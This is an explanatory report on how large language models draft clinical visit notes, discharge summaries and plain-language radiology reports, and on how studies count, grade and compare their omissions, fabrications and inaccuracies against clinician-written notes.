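# Large language models in clinical work: how they are tested for visit notes, discharge summaries and plain-language reports

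## What the tools draft, from what, and who signs

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict what is likely to come next in a text. It writes by making that prediction over and over. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models can write fluently on almost any subject, but what they write may be false, because the prediction itself does not check sentences against the facts. Hospitals and clinics now use them to draft documents that doctors and nurses would otherwise type themselves.

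A visit note records the patient's complaint and the clinician's findings, conclusion and plan. The clinician reads it again at the next appointment, and colleagues and, in many countries, billing staff also read it. A discharge summary is written at the end of a hospital stay for the family doctor or whoever else takes over the patient's care. It covers why the patient came in, what the hospital did, which medicines changed and what still needs follow-up. A radiology report is a radiologist's interpretation of a scan, written in medical language for the doctor who ordered it, though many patients can now open it online.

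All of these go into the electronic health record, the database in which a hospital or practice keeps a patient's notes, test results, prescriptions and letters. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly two hours of documentation for every hour of direct clinical work, which largely explains why doctors have welcomed the tools.

A draft is text that a model has written and no clinician has yet checked or signed. The source is what the model worked from, such as a conversation, a patient's record or a radiologist's report. How a draft can go wrong, and who can notice, depends a good deal on the route from source to draft.

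### From a conversation to a visit note

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the visit note. British documents call it ambient voice technology. Older dictation software types out what a doctor says to it, whereas an ambient scribe picks up the patient's side of the conversation too, as Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*. The usual sequence runs like this:

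1. A phone or a microphone in the room records the consultation. The clinician can influence the result here only by speaking. If she presses on a patient's abdomen and finds it tender but says nothing, the finding is not in the source. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, point out that body language and visible distress escape the software for the same reason.
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript and may label who said what. Some products let the clinician read the transcript, mend it and move a sentence to the right speaker; others may not, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises buyers to ask.
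3. A language model condenses the transcript into a note, often following a template. It may also suggest billing or diagnostic codes and draft a referral letter, so one misheard word can turn up in several documents.
4. The clinician reads the draft, edits it and approves it.
5. The note enters the record, either through a direct link or because the clinician pastes it in. From then on a correction means amending a document that other people may already have used.

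Pasting text also risks putting it in the wrong patient's file. Of the current users Derksen and colleagues surveyed, 55% had a scribe integrated into their computer system. It matters how long the supplier keeps the audio, because once it is gone, nobody can check whether the patient said fifteen or fifty.

Patients are sometimes the last people to check what an AI scribe has written. According to Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026), people told their local Healthwatch, a body that represents patients in England, that scribes were causing errors in their medical records. Those complaints led the national organisation to commission a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026.

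### From the record to a summary

A discharge summary, or the overview a doctor wants before meeting a new patient, is drafted from existing written records. Because a patient with a long illness may have hundreds of documents, many repetitive and a few crucial, software selects some of the material and the model writes the summary from that selection. The doctor normally sees only the finished text, so nobody is well placed to correct a bad selection when it happens.

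*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes one way of making the selection visible. The method starts with a fixed set of elements that a summary for a patient with heart failure should cover. The model extracts the answers from the record and only then writes the summary, in which key details link to their source documents. In a pilot, physicians who relied on these summaries often finished reviewing the record faster, with no loss of accuracy. The links help readers check what the summary includes, but they are much less useful for catching what is missing because the software never retrieved a document.

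A clinician signs the discharge summary too. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, gives the example of a product that drafts a discharge summary from the record and transcripts of conversations, for a clinician to review and edit. A reviewer who looked after the patient all week will notice a missing complication, but one who came on duty that morning has to look for it in the record that the tool was supposed to spare him from reading. If an old note wrongly lists diabetes, even a perfectly faithful summary will repeat the error.

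### From a radiology report to plain language

Simplification means rewriting a medical document in plain language for the patient. The model receives the finished report with an instruction to rewrite it for a reader without medical training. For example, "no acute intracranial abnormality" might become "the scan shows no new problem, such as bleeding, inside your head". In a hospital-run service, a radiologist or the doctor who ordered the scan can compare the two versions before the patient gets the new one. This takes little time because both texts fit on a page or so.

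Patients can also paste the report into a chatbot at home, in which case no clinician checks the simplified version before they read it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, run in January and February 2026, 46% of physicians would never or only rarely want their patients to use AI to interpret radiology reports and images. In the same survey, 30% thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them about it. Patients who couldn't understand the original report are poorly placed to find errors in the simplified version.

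### Omissions, fabrications and inaccuracies

Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she takes 5 mg of amlodipine a day for her blood pressure and that her chest has begun to feel tight when she climbs stairs. The doctor renews the prescription, orders an ECG and does not listen to her lungs.

An omission is something important in the source that is missing from the draft. Recording the patient's blood pressure but leaving out her chest tightness is a dangerous omission. A fabrication, which many papers call a hallucination, is something in the draft that the source does not support, such as "lungs clear on examination". An inaccuracy is something in the source that the draft states wrongly, such as a dose of 10 mg when the source gives a different one.

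Topaz and colleagues list misinterpretations and statements attributed to the wrong speaker separately, but most of these are inaccuracies in the sense used here, because the draft misreports something said in the conversation. Derksen and colleagues mention scribes that confused "did" with "did not". NHS England warns of a patient's hypothetical remark turning into a confirmed diagnosis. One assessor might call this an inaccuracy and another a fabrication, which is part of why published error rates are hard to compare. Small errors can harm patients. Topaz and colleagues recall an older speech recognition system that produced "no vascular flow" where the doctor had said "normal vascular flow", and the patient underwent an unnecessary procedure.

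An omission leaves nothing on the page to check, so the reviewer has to remember the conversation or reread the source. The reviewer also has to judge whether the missing information matters. Clinicians leave things out all the time, often rightly. In a small study of home nursing that Topaz and colleagues cite, about half of the patient problems discussed were never recorded, some because the nurses did not think them serious enough. A model that wrote everything down would avoid omissions but make the important information harder for the next reader to find.

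### Clinician review

In clinician review, the clinician responsible for a draft reads, edits and signs it. NHS England tells organisations to make sure users review and approve a scribe's output before doing anything further with it. By signing, the clinician adopts the draft as their own statement and takes on much of the responsibility for it. According to Derksen and colleagues, NHS England wrote to general practitioners (GPs, the British family doctors) in June 2025 telling them to stop using scribes that did not meet its standards, and added that the individual user or the practice was liable.

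*AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) uses a three-stage scheme from earlier work on digital scribes. In the first stage, people write with aids such as dictation and templates. In the second, software turns conversations into summaries and people check them. In the third, software handles the documentation alone and calls on a person only for exceptions. The paper places current practice in the second stage. Much therefore depends on the human check, but a draft saves time partly by sparing people from thinking through every sentence, which a careful check requires. NHS England lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, among the risks that hospitals must deal with.

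### Why a summary can steer a decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations for a decision, such as an alert that two drugs interact. The legal definition varies by country. A tool that only drafts documents makes no recommendations, and the MHRA does not treat it as a medical device. Researchers and regulators still discuss drafting tools alongside decision support because doctors act on what they have read, and they often read the summary instead of the record.

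The choice of facts in a summary can affect a patient's care, most clearly in emergency medicine. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors there condense a patient's history and current problem into a single sentence, the "one-liner", to support rapid decisions. A man of 58 with an anxiety disorder and two coronary stents could be summarized as "58-year-old with anxiety, presenting with chest pain" or "58-year-old with two coronary stents, presenting with chest pain". Both are true and neither contains a recommendation, but the second will probably get him to a cardiologist sooner.

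Models also differ from clinicians in what they include. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records and agreed that 91.9% of the clinician-written ones were free of superfluous information, compared with 40.5% of the model's. The model was better at including important information. Which summary is more useful depends on how much time the reader has, so an emergency doctor and a GP planning a long appointment might well prefer different ones.

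Some users ask their scribe for help with clinical decisions, which goes beyond the product's purpose. About 9% of the current users who described their use to Derksen and colleagues said they did this, for instance to identify possible diagnoses or cross-check a treatment plan.

### How widely clinicians use them

The 2026 AMA survey gives the most detailed recent picture for the United States. In it, 1,342 physicians reported which uses of AI they had already adopted in their own practice.

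| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' online messages | 9% | 19% |

The categories overlap, so the figures do not add up to a total. Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors, got a similar result for voice-based documentation tools alone. In January 2026, 29% of the US physicians it surveyed used them, up from 20% the previous April.

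Adoption is much higher when counted by hospital. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* put it at 62.6% in June 2025 among the 2,784 hospitals that used Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records. That figure is a limited measure of daily use because it leaves out the majority of US hospitals, which use other vendors, and counts every hospital in a health system that had adopted an ambient scribe or was still installing one, even if only a few departments had access.

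British surveys disagree about how many GPs use ambient scribes. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs were using one, on average in 60% of their consultations, and that a further 23% had used one and stopped. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs in August 2025, found 14%. Growth between the two surveys may account for some of the gap, but the samples probably matter more. Men made up 58% of the respondents in Derksen and colleagues' survey but 41% of GPs in England, and men were more likely to use scribes. Weighting the results to match the workforce did not lower the figure, but weighting cannot correct for any GPs who answered the survey because they like scribes. Official policy now favours adoption. In January 2026, seven months after the letter about non-compliant products, NHS England urged health organisations to use a new registry of 19 suppliers, which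 certify themselves (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026).

Research has likewise moved from the laboratory to the clinic. In the early tests collected in *Prospects for AI clinical summarization*, researchers ran GPT-4 and other models on stored records and radiology reports. They scored the output with automatic measures of similarity to a reference text and, in some cases, with clinicians' ratings. By mid-2025 researchers had evaluated tools in live use, but Leung and colleagues describe these evaluations as small, short pilots whose volunteers may already have been keen on the technology. Larger studies have since appeared, including the multisite study reported in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Another is a trial in which Lukac and colleagues compared two ambient scribes with usual documentation,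 summarised in Cheng's (2026) *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*.

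## How errors in a draft are counted

Published error rates for AI-drafted visit notes run from about 1% to nearly 100%. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences they checked. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found at least one error in 31.3% of notes, and in 96.5% of a sample of those notes when they applied a looser rule. Both teams used mock GP consultations from the same public collection, so differences in the conversations probably explain little of the gap. Much of it comes from whether the rate was calculated per sentence or per note, and from what each team counted as an error.

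### Per sentence, per note or per error

Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write a note from each of a set of transcripts of consultations between real clinicians and actors playing patients. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and looked for clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled the two doctors' disagreements. The team did this in 18 rounds of 25 notes, changing the prompt or the workflow as it went. Of the 12,999 sentences in the 450 notes, 191 contained a hallucination, a term the paper uses for more than invented content. Only 82 of the 191 were fabrications in the paper's narrow sense. Another 56 denied something the conversation had established, which this report counts as an inaccuracy.

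Clinicians sign whole notes, and the notes in this study averaged 29 sentences, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence can affect a large share of notes. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that the note has none is 0.9853^30, or about 64%. The chance that it has at least one is therefore about 36%.

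The real share of notes affected should be lower, because errors cluster. A mumbling patient or a badly designed prompt can produce several errors in one note while other notes have none. If hallucinations always came in pairs, the same 1.47% would affect only about 20% of notes. In one of the study's rounds, the model listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from the list, and the doctors found 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. In a later round with a more refined prompt, they found three. The 1.47% is an average over all of these rounds, including set-ups the team rejected, so it does not describe any product a clinic could buy. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments began with the prompts from its own product.

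The study's omission rate, 3.45%, is a share of transcript sentences, while its hallucination rate, 1.47%, is a share of note sentences. Transcripts are much longer than notes (about 110 sentences against 29), so comparing the rates makes omissions look only about twice as common. The doctors marked 1,712 omissions and 191 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one. They judged that 44% of the hallucinations, but only 17% of the omissions, could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A hallucination was therefore more likely to matter than an omission, as the paper stresses, but there were still 286 serious omissions against 84 serious hallucinations.

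Some audits report each type of error as a share of all errors. Clinicians can use these shares to see which type to look for, but not how often it occurs. If a scribe makes one error in a thousand notes and that error is an omission, its omission share is 100%. If a supplier halves its scribe's fabrications and changes nothing else, the omission share rises.

### What counts as an error

The review standard is the rule assessors follow to decide what counts as an error. Suppose a patient describes burning pain after meals and six months of daily ibuprofen on an empty stomach, and the draft lists a peptic ulcer as a likely diagnosis, although the doctor never mentioned one. A literal-minded assessor will call this a fabrication, while another will say any doctor would have written it.

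In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition of an error changes the count. They had a language model check the notes from 100 consultations claim by claim. Told to flag anything nobody had said outright, it flagged 35.2% of claims on average. They then told it to accept paraphrases, medical terms for lay words and reasonable clinical inferences, and gave it medical reference material to consult. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators flagged.

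The team works for Augnito, a supplier of clinical documentation software, and concludes that the literal standard is wrong. This is surely right for paraphrase, since "postprandial pain" is a fair rendering of "pain after every meal". It is harder to accept for diagnoses, because a doctor who did not mention an ulcer may have been thinking of something else, and once she signs the note she is on record as having suspected one.

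### Three scribes and 565 notes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes (A, B and C). Of these, 57 were mock British GP consultations and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40 and seeded 30 of them with details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C worked from recordings, and scribe A worked from transcripts. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation, using different templates, which brought the total to 565 notes.

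Language models did most of the counting. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for one kind of failure on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each of these with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any candidate if they could defend doing so at all. Where they disagreed, a third model decided. The 618 remaining candidates were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

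The upheld findings were concentrated in a minority of notes, partly because several of the twelve passes could pick up the same mistake. There were 1.09 findings per note on average, but more than half of the notes had none and one had 18. If the 618 findings had been spread at random, about two thirds of the notes would have had at least one. The team estimates that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Spread at random, those would have affected about 37% of notes, which is not far above the actual share.

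The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but scribe B recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another 93, the scribe invented the patient's name or sex. Scribe C called one patient, whose name was inaudible, "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Scribe A left out diagnoses the doctor had told the patient (53 findings), while scribes B and C turned words like "yesterday" into calendar dates (44). Scribes B and C also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations (42). In one such call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and scribe C's note included an examination section describing the rash.

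None of the scribes had access to a patient record. In a hospital, the record would usually supply the patient's name and sex, and the software would know the date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. As Fox and colleagues point out, this is still not an estimate for a scribe linked to the record, because the link might prevent other errors too. It might also create new ones when the record and the conversation disagree.

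Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had upheld. A physician among the authors agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But the samples also contained 13 candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all of these to be genuine errors too. In total, the clinicians rejected one of 46 items. The samples contained no planted false alarms, so it is impossible to tell whether the clinicians would have recognised one.

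The 31.3% also depends on the mix of consultations. The share of notes with an error was 43.4% for the British mock consultations and 13.5% for the ten scenarios that an author wrote without knowing about the traps. A hospital with different patients, accents and specialties should expect a different figure. The results also do not establish which scribe is best. Scribe A had the lowest rate, 21.3% against 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but it worked from transcripts rather than audio. When invented identities and dates are excluded, C has a lower rate than B.

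All four authors declare a commercial interest. They work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, and they advise buyers to ask how a supplier arrived at its error rate. They have published their prompts, the models' verdicts and the transcript passages behind each finding. They have not named the products or released the notes, because the suppliers' terms restrict republication. Outsiders can therefore rerun the method but can't fully check the results for these three scribes.

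### The same candidates under a different instruction

The team then had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from a sample of 115 notes again, changing only the instruction. The original instruction was to reject anything the model could explain as a paraphrase, a documentation convention, a justified inference or a clinically unimportant point, and to reject when in doubt. The new one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

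| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review kept everything that the strict panel had kept and added 889 candidates, many of them real but small faults. For example, it upheld 88.5% of the candidates for text under the wrong heading, compared with 4.3% under the strict panel. Fox and colleagues do not claim that either figure is the true rate, and they could not determine it from their data. The choice of model also matters. Had GPT-5.5 reviewed the notes alone under the same strict instruction, the paper might have reported a rate of one note in two.

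The review standard also changes which types of error seem common. A wrong dose is easy to confirm, and the strict panel upheld 32.2% of candidate errors of that kind. To uphold an omission, a reviewer must decide that the missing fact belonged in the note, and the panel upheld 6.1% of candidate omissions. It also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which accounted for 10 of the 40 rejections the team examined. This probably explains most of why omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits with human reviewers.

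The disagreement with one earlier study almost disappears when omissions are counted per note. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. In a pilot that Medical Economics (2026) describes, 31 physicians used a scribe with their own patients, reviewed 356 of the resulting notes and found omissions in 18%. The similarity may be partly luck, since the two teams used quite different methods.

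Bergman and colleagues (2026), in a preprint that Fox and colleagues discuss, counted errors in the same AI-written notes in two ways. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2%. All the authors have ties to the supplier of the product they tested. The clinicians may have missed three quarters of the errors, or the software may have raised many false alarms, and these explanations have opposite implications for safety. Asking more clinicians may not settle the question, because clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error. In another 2026 preprint from the same group, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even 24.4% could be too low, since automated checkers are much worse at noticing missing text than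 added text.

### Grading harm

A plain count gives a wrong pronoun the same weight as a wrong dose, so many studies also grade errors by how much harm they could do. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. They then graded the major errors by how often they occurred and how bad the result could be, using a scheme based on the safety assessment of medical devices. The severity scale runs from minor upset or a brief injury to death or permanent incapacity in several patients.

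Other researchers have adapted a harm scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. Hospitals use the scale to record harm to patients after an incident. Reviewers of drafts have no incident to assess, so they estimate how likely an error is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. *Doctor to AI take down this note for me*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes a Stanford study that used the scale this way. The reviewers did not know whether a clinician or a model had made each error, which matters because people may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly.

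Grades like these depend on who gives them. The models in Fox and colleagues' audit graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change what a clinician does or put the patient at risk. The share is high partly because earlier filters had removed most trivial errors. When the two clinicians regraded samples, the physician author raised 4 of 20 grades and the independent clinician lowered 3 of 12. No grade moved by more than one step, so the scale is usable, but a difference of a few percentage points between two studies in the share of critical errors means little.

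Grading errors by severity can make an alarming error rate look mild. In the pilot with 31 physicians, 18% of the notes had an omission and 11.5% a hallucination, yet 94.7% were free of significant errors. The physicians were grading notes on their own consultations. Knowing what had happened in the room should help them notice omissions, but busy doctors reviewing their own notes may also let errors pass.

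### Quality scores

Some studies have readers score the note as a whole instead of counting errors. The usual instrument is the PDQI-9, the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument. Readers give the note 1 to 5 points each for being up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent, so the total runs from 9 to 45. Researchers often modify it for AI-written notes. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human-Generated Visit Notes* reports a comparison that used a ten-item version with a maximum of 50.

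The total score can hide a dangerous error. A note that is clear, complete and well organised but gives ten times the right dose of a blood thinner might lose four points for accuracy and still score 41 out of 45, higher than a safe but rambling note.

Readers also disagree when they score the same note. Walker and colleagues (2017, cited by Fox and colleagues) had two raters score each of 220 emergency department notes. The correlation between the two scores was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, so one rater's score was almost no guide to the other's. *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, a white paper from Suki, a company that sells a scribe, reports that raters of 84 pairs of notes could not agree on what counted as a hallucination and were unreliable even on accuracy. It also reports that the PDQI-9 was originally validated in 2012 on nine inpatient notes from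 three charts. Suki has an interest in discrediting a test that scribes often do badly on, but its results agree with Walker's, which predate the current scribes. Readers also want different things from a note. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, psychologists gave the notes lower marks for succinctness than physicians did, perhaps because they wanted more of the patient's story.

Weak agreement between raters adds noise to the scores, but the noise doesn't matter when there are many raters and the difference is large. HealthDay reports that for one case of back pain, the human-written notes averaged 43.8 and the AI-written ones 20.3. Inconsistent scoring is unlikely to produce that gap when every rater is blind to who wrote the note. It could more easily produce a difference of two or three points, which a hospital comparing two products is more likely to see.

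### Notes written by people

Judging whether a scribe makes records better or worse requires comparing the error rate in its drafts with the rate in ordinary notes, which also contain many errors. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. According to figures quoted in *Ambient AI in primary care*, one in five American patients who read their own notes reported a mistake, and 40% of those considered it serious. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for the consultations they audited, so they couldn't make this comparison.

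To compare error rates in doctors' notes and AI scribes' notes, the same assessors have to apply the same standard to both, as a team at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa did for 49 consultations in *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*. Otherwise, a difference in the rates may come from the standard. Even when the standard is the same, notes with equal error rates may not be equally risky. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* points out that doctors copy old mistakes forward from one note to the next, whereas a scribe's errors may be more uniform and harder for a reader to spot.

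### When reviewers find no errors

If a hospital checks 25 drafts and finds no dangerous errors, the true share of drafts with a dangerous error could still be as high as about 12%, which is the 95% upper limit. Let p be that true share. If the drafts are independent, the chance that all n of them have no dangerous error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

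Asgari and colleagues' most successful prompt for structured notes produced no major omissions in 25 notes. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 12%. Luck is also a greater risk here because the team picked this round as one of the best of 18. The same rule applies to Fox and colleagues' study, where an independent clinician rejected none of 12 upheld findings, so up to a quarter of such findings could be false. A hospital would need about 3,000 notes without a dangerous error to show that fewer than one note in 1,000 contains one.

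The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the clinicians in Bergman and colleagues' study really missed three quarters of the errors, reviewers like them who found no errors in 100 notes could rule out only error rates above about 12%.

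## Visit notes: where errors come from and how drafts compare with human notes

An ambient scribe makes a note in stages, and each stage after the first works only from the previous stage's output. Kuhn (2026) points out in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* that these later stages have no access to the consultation itself. If speech recognition turns "now chest pain" into "no chest pain", the language model receives a clear and plausible statement, and nothing in the transcript marks it as wrong. Who could have prevented an error also depends on the stage where it arose. A doctor can help the recording capture her findings by saying them aloud, but only the supplier can change how the model condenses a transcript.

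### From the microphone to the record

The microphone misses gestures, findings that no one says aloud and, as Kuhn adds, the doctor's unspoken reasoning. The transcript may also leave out parts of overlapping speech and side conversations.

Speech recognition then picks the words that best fit the sound and the usual patterns of the language. Drug names are a weak point, probably because they are rare and many sound alike. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists using a scribe in Dutch saw pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid, transcribed as "plantenzorg" (plant care), and nebivolol, a heart drug, as "patient rapporteert geen lol" (patient reports no fun). These errors are obvious, but a swap between two real drugs is much harder to notice. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), one tested product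 replaced entacapone, a Parkinson's drug, with an epilepsy drug.

The software also has to work out who said what. If it gets this wrong, the note can record the doctor's question as the patient's complaint, or a mother's diabetes as her daughter's, even if the words are right. Physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) found a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. Such errors are hard to spot because the sentences read naturally.

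The language model then condenses the transcript, leaving most of it out. Because it writes by predicting likely text, it can also add things that usually appear in such a note. Australian doctors at a webinar described a scribe that made up a neurological examination, according to AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’*. Other errors change the meaning of what the doctor said. One draft in Taylor and colleagues' pilot turned a conditional instruction about a medicine into a flat order to take it for a month. In a consultation that Fox and colleagues audited, the doctor explicitly withdrew a treatment, but two scribes recorded it as given.

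The model's instructions often include a template with fixed headings. A heading such as "Physical examination" calls for text even when the consultation took place by telephone. This may be one reason two scribes in Fox and colleagues' study recorded examinations that nobody could have done. A heading also doesn't guarantee the right content. In several of Anderson and colleagues' cases, the doctor stated the suspected diagnosis and the reasoning aloud, but the products still failed to combine them into an assessment.

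Some AI scribes take information from the patient's record as well as adding to it, so errors in a note may reach the next draft once the clinician transfers the note to the record. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Suki's product starts by retrieving information about the patient and the visit.

### How much the transcript contributes

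Anderson and colleagues checked transcripts and notes separately. They tested four commercial scribes and one free one by playing recordings of 14 simulated consultations from a laptop to a phone about a foot away in a quiet room. They compared the transcripts with professional ones and marked the notes against a list of key facts that two clinical experts had written for each case. Missing, false and partly correct facts all counted as errors.

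The transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors per case that could have affected the note, but only 19.5% of them did, or between two and three per case. The notes had an average of 16.4 key facts missing or wrong, or about 13 without the free product, which supplied no transcript to check. The two counts measure errors differently, so the comparison is rough, but most of the errors in the notes seem to have arisen after the transcript, when the model wrote the note.

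| Product | Transcript errors per case | Key facts missing or wrong | Quality score (PDQI-9, maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 16.7% | 35.0 |
| B | 6.3 | 23.2% | 38.4 |
| C | 20.9 | 22.1% | 39.4 |
| D | 22.1 | 23.3% | 35.5 |
| E (free) | no transcript | 46.1% | 32.3 |

Product C's transcripts had more than three times as many errors as B's, yet its notes were no worse. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the model can partly compensate for a faulty transcript. In principle, it could turn "plant care" back into pantoprazole if the patient had just complained of acid reflux. The same preference for plausible text can also lead a model to add an examination that never happened. Correcting errors this way works least well for medicines, because the wrong drug is often plausible too. Medication errors were the most common kind in the study, and many seemed to start in the transcript.

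Omissions made up 76.3% of all errors and were involved in nine of the 13 errors that the team thought could cause severe harm or death. Two products left out an aspirin allergy that a pregnant woman had reported. The only error rated as risking death came from the free product. The doctor had said that a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needed immediate admission and a specific antibiotic. According to the note, the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only after confirming an infection.

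A doctor cannot easily predict from one product's errors what another will miss. All five products got the same 35.8% of the key facts right and the same 4.3% wrong. The remaining 60% or so were right in some notes and wrong in others. When one product got a fact wrong, another usually recorded it correctly from the same audio, so the conversation was rarely the cause of the error.

The PDQI-9 quality scores would have been a poor guide to accuracy. Product A had the fewest errors, but its notes scored significantly lower than product C's. The team reported a significant difference in errors only for the free product.

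### Scripted conversations and real patients

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) transcribed recordings of 11 real outpatient consultations and removed identifying details, and a senior physician tidied the wording. Medical residents then read the doctor's lines aloud while a researcher read the patient's, with one of two commercial scribes running. Each product drafted 22 notes. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes (70%).

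Omissions accounted for 83% of product A's errors and 54% of product B's. Both made about three errors per note, so A left out about 2.5 things per note and B about 1.5. But B had 15 cases of irrelevant or misplaced text, compared with four for A. One resident complained that a note had "harped on the steroid injections", which did not matter. B may have written more down, and a buyer who compared only omissions would miss the irrelevant and misplaced text. Omissions were also widespread in smaller tests. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products left something out.

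Two people taking turns to read a script are easier for a scribe to follow than real patients, who interrupt, mumble and change their minds. Taylor and colleagues tested a scribe on real visits in a pilot with 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The physicians who took part in the quality review rated 356 drafts from their own visits. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and details from the visit that were misstated, attributed to the wrong person or included by accident in 9.3%. About a third of the notes had at least one problem that the physician rated as carrying some risk. Biro and colleagues found errors in 70% of their notes, but they counted errors of any kind.

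The lower figure does not show that the scribe was better. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, typically reviewed a draft about four hours after the visit, and spent a median of 38 seconds filling in the form. The form defined an omission as something the physician would have included in their own note, so details the physician had forgotten or never thought worth recording did not count.

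Even so, the physicians judged that 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly said a patient had diabetes. A third left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. The 31 physicians produced 7,545 drafts in the two months. If the reviewed notes were typical, about 400 of those drafts had an error this serious, but this is only a rough estimate because the notes were not a random sample.

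The supplier also measured how much of each draft the physicians rewrote, but this is a poor guide to accuracy. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice. But all 26 ear, nose and throat notes in the quality review got full marks, so the specialists were presumably rewriting for style.

### Accents, interpreters, telephone calls and children

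These audits mostly leave out the conversations that are hardest to record. In emergency departments, clinicians tend to use AI scribes for less urgent visits without an interpreter (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*), so error rates from live use there will mostly reflect easier conversations.

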